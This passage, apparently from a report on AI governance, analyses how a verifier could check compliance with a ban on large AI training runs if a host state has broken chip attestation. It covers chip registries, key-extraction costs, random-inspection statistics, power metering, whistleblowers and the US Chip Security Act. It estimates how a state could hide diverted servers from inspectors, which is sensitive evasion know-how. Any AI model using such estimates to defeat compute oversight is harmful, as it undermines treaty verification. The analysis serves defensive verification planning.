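The voltage attack on AMD's processors took up to about six hours per chip. A host could still break GPUs that met the 34-day standard, but it would not get the last key until the hardware was due for replacement.

The 34 days must apply after the host has learned the attack method and extracted any secret that the GPUs share. O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving chips of the same type different security circuits, so that a method developed on one chip works on only part of the fleet.

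The host's chance of being noticed grows with each attempt. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of killing the GPU in a suspicious way or leaving a mark that an inspector finds, the host has about a 20 percent chance of getting through all 1,600 unnoticed. If the risk per attempt is 0.5 percent, that chance falls to about 0.03 percent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but a laboratory that has perfected a clean method might leave no trace on any of them, so the verifier shouldn't take the second figure too literally.

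The two states could test both numbers before signing a treaty. They could give a laboratory 50 GPUs to learn on, at a cost of about $1.5 million, then measure how long the next ten take and what marks the work leaves. The result would hold only for the methods the laboratory tried, but a verifier could plan around it, unlike a rating such as "medium".

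## Verifying a training ban when attestation may be broken

A verifier will rarely know whether the host state has broken some of the chips that sign its reports. It can still plan for that case by minimizing what the host gains from each broken chip and by collecting evidence that doesn't come from the chips.

### One challenge for every chip

The cheapest safeguard is a registry that lists every declared processor and GPU by its permanent identity. The verifier challenges each chip separately and accepts an answer only if the certificate behind the signature names that chip, so a state can use one stolen key to hide only one diverted server.

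The registry should record the chip's identity number rather than its attestation key because, as *TEE Anchor* points out, keys change with every security update. Intel puts such a number in its certificates, and AMD puts one in its attestation reports. A thief can't attach a stolen key to another chip's number, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the number of the chip it came from.

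Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes compiling a directory of chips and their owners, starting at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometers or below. Monitors could count the chips there, follow them through packaging and shipping, and record each chip's final owner. If a batch went missing, its last holder would be responsible. Shavit thinks a consortium of governments would have to run this, because no single verifier could watch the whole supply chain.

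The registry doesn't reveal forged answers if the host has stolen the chip's own key. It also does nothing against DDRop or Fabricked, which make a genuine chip sign a false measurement.

### What it costs to rob the whole fleet

WireTap took at most 45 minutes to extract an Intel server's attestation key. Assume, purely for illustration, that every server in a fleet of 10,000 takes that long:

10,000 servers × 0.75 hours = 7,500 hours

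One set of equipment running day and night would need about ten months. Ten sets would need 750 hours, or about 31 days, and would cost less than $10,000 in total. The estimate excludes the time needed to remove and rerack servers. If that tripled the time, 30 sets would still finish in about a month.

The same ten sets would need only 15 hours to extract the 200 keys required to divert 200 servers, so the registry won't stop a state unless each chip resists attack for far longer.

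The key thefts might show up as outages. With ten sets of equipment in use, only ten servers would be down at any moment, or 0.1 percent of the fleet, which ordinary failures would hide. But over the month, each of the 10,000 servers would go offline once, about 320 a day, and a verifier that logged every missed challenge could notice this. The host could avoid detection by stealing the keys before the servers enter the registry, which is a good reason to start the registry at the factory.

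### Opening machines at random

Inspectors can't open 10,000 servers, but they don't have to. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for the number of items to examine:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

If the host has altered 2 percent of the machines, each machine that the inspectors pick at random has a 98 percent chance of being unaltered. The chance that 150 picks are all unaltered is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered machine. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so the same 150 inspections would be enough for a million servers if 2 percent of them were altered.

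The calculation assumes that an altered machine looks altered. The next table drops that assumption for a fleet of 10,000, again with 150 inspections.

| Altered machines | Chance that inspectors recognize one when they open it | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 95% |
| 200 | 50% | 78% |
| 200 | 10% | 26% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 26% |
| 5 | 100% | 7% |

If the alteration leaves no trace, inspectors wouldn't find it even if they opened every machine in the country. Shavit's proposal assumes that a host with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, but also that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from an inspector. The second assumption is plausible for ion-beam attacks and for chips in tamper-evident packaging, which Shavit also recommends. It fits key theft on today's servers poorly, because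 a host can remove the interposer afterward and the voltage attack on AMD's processors doesn't mark the chip.

More inspections do help when only a small number of machines have been altered. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 20 altered machines, inspectors would have to open about 1,500.

Whether 20 servers matter depends on what they could train. By Shavit's figures, GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, took as much computing as one H100 can do in 3,640 days. Twenty servers with eight H100s each could repeat that in about 23 days. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, would take them half a year. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 400 times GPT-3, would take 25 years. Real training is slower, because the figures assume that every GPU constantly runs at full speed. A treaty that bans only very large runs could therefore still work if verification missed 20 servers, at least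 until better algorithms let the same servers train more capable models.

Shavit uses the same reasoning to estimate how many inspectors would be needed. Catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, with 90 percent probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year in a world with 10 million AI chips, or 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. But Shavit assumes that every chip keeps a log of the weights it has held, and a host that could falsify the log undetected would defeat the inspectors too.

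A government could also spread a banned run across several companies, so that each contributes only a few chips. Shavit proposes drawing the sample from all the companies' chips together.

Inspectors need to arrive before the host can remove the evidence of tampering. According to Baker, countries grant access to declared facilities on two hours' notice under the IAEA's stricter rules, while the older rules allowed 24 hours. Suppose a host has interposers in 200 servers and ten technicians who each need 15 minutes to remove one. They would need five hours to clear every server. With two hours' notice, they could clear only 80, and 150 inspections would have about an 84 percent chance of finding at least one of the remaining 120.

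Shavit also suggests that the host could send the selected chips to a neutral site, which would keep foreign inspectors out of its data centers. The inspectors would have better equipment there, but the host would have time to remove an interposer before shipping the server, so on-site inspection is safer against interposers.

### Evidence from outside the chip

Inspectors who can't find a stolen key might still detect the theft or the training it conceals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* organizes the options into six layers. One is the chips' own security features. Two use added devices, which either record the traffic between chips or measure things like power use. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that the others still work if one fails.

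The power-measuring layer can work without any attestation key. The host declares what its GPUs have been doing. Computers that both sides trust rerun random samples of the declared work and check that the results match. Power meters then show whether the GPUs did much more work than the host declared, even if a server forges its attestation reports, because secret training still draws power.

The method's weak point is its margin of error. If the meters could be off by 5 percent across 80,000 GPUs, a host could hide the work of 4,000 of them. In a year, 4,000 H100s could complete the training run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations that would take 20 servers 25 years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends the method mainly where large error bars are acceptable.

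Redundancy helps only if the layers fail independently. If cameras, meters and staff each independently had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the host would escape all of them one time in eight. But the cameras and meters are in the host's buildings, and a laboratory that can defeat the seals on one device can probably defeat those on another. According to the paper, the chip and device layers will probably be circumventable until researchers solve a long list of problems.

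Whistleblowers and spies could expose a violation even if the state has broken attestation. The paper proposes anonymous reports, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between employees and the verifier, to make it harder for the state to silence anyone who wants to talk. According to the paper, nobody knows how well this would work, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

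Baker's review of nuclear arms control gives some support to relying on people. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. Except in Iraq, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. Under its older rules, the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Attestation has the same limitation, because it covers only chips that the host has declared.

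Baker's plan for detecting altered chips combines random inspections with video surveillance and human sources. Cameras would run in data centers, in storage and in transit. They can catch some tampering that inspections miss by showing that someone opened a server when no repair was on record, even if the footage doesn't show what the person did. They wouldn't catch the BadFuse attack on AMD's Milan processors, because a host can carry it out through the server's remote-management controller.

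Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while secure chips are years away. They also favor limiting the cables between groups of GPUs. A group of 128, for example, would have fast links inside it and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link is enough for inference, which only needs to send out text, but training across many groups doesn't work well over it because the groups constantly have to exchange large model updates.

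Inspectors could check most of this by looking at the cabling, without trusting a signature from any chip. The limit would still let 128 H100s repeat GPT-3's training in about four weeks, or PaLM's in under eight months, so it restricts the size of a run but doesn't enforce a complete ban. Scher and Thiergart also expect distributed training methods to improve, which would make slow links less of an obstacle.

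### Vouching for the building

Cloud companies face a similar problem but have responded differently: they have started to certify who controls a machine or where it is. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services check that a server is in a guarded data center and now also accept only particular processors that they know to be in safe places.

*TEE Anchor* describes a simple scheme in which an organization that runs servers reads each processor's identity number and signs a certificate for it. A customer verifies the attestation report as usual, then checks that the number in the report matches a certificate from an organization the customer trusts. An attacker who steals a key from a server at home fails this check, because no reputable organization has certified that processor. In tests, the extra step took about five milliseconds. The organization can also withdraw a certificate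 immediately, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

*TEE Anchor* compares several alternatives:

- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in much the same way, but only for Intel's own TEEs.
- AMD's alternative signing key shows which cloud provider a report came from.
- Data Center Execution Assurance adds evidence from a TPM, whose key the cloud provider certifies.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations. Registration can require members to see the machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority has to approve each addition.

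All of these assume that the operator is honest and the attacker is somewhere else. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines. Under a treaty, a certificate could correctly identify the processor, building and company while the host state's engineers were attacking the server. The government could also order the company to sign a certificate for a processor in a military laboratory. A foreign cloud company would be harder to pressure, but its data center would still be on the host's territory and have local staff.

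The method is more useful if someone else signs. An inspector from the verifier's side could read each processor's number in the declared hall and certify it, which would produce the registry described above. Proof of Cloud is closer to this than the others because its members don't have to trust one operator. But the certificate would show only where the processor was when the inspector saw it.

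### What the host state fears

The host has its own reasons to distrust the hardware. A foreign manufacturer could have built in a hidden function that leaks data or shuts the GPU down on a signal. Under a treaty, such a function could also make the GPU sign a false report that the host was training. Tamper resistance makes hidden functions harder to rule out, because a GPU that erases its keys when opened is also harder to inspect for legitimate reasons.

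The two sides could agree to let the host take apart a random sample of the GPUs to look for back doors. If the manufacturer had put a back door in only some of them, the host could use the same sampling formula as the verifier. A back door in the design would be in every GPU, so taking apart one would be enough if the host's engineers could recognize the back door among 80 billion transistors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists matching a scan of a finished chip to its published design as an unsolved problem. The host's engineers would also get practice for an attack from every GPU they took apart.

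Shavit recommends that chip designers use open-source designs for the part of the chip that holds the keys, so that a distrustful government can check the designs for back doors. Google's OpenTitan project has produced one, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to adopt another, called Caliptra. An open design doesn't show that the factory built exactly that circuit, but the part holding the keys is small, so it is easier to compare with its plans than a whole GPU.

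Monitoring devices raise the same suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that both states use identical, simple devices with published designs, and that the host scan them and take a random sample apart. The host could also keep the devices off the internet and limit how much data they can send.

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a company blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in back door or kill switch would create a weakness for hackers to exploit.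 China had no good way to check Nvidia's denial, because the company's GPU firmware is closed.

### The American chip-location bill

The tracking functions that China's regulator objected to are close to becoming a legal requirement in the United States. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows tracking through facility inspections, company declarations, or signals from the chip that reveal its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements,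 though they never put this in writing.

The act was not yet law in early December 2026. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that by December congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final text. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

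The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia has already announced that it would require smaller AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of GPUs for US government audits.

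Location tracking could help a treaty verifier notice that declared GPUs had gone missing, but it wouldn't show what the remaining GPUs were computing. The location signal also needs a secret key in the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracts the key can fake the location. Extracting it might be difficult for a smuggler, but a host state could use the same laboratories it would use to forge attestation reports.
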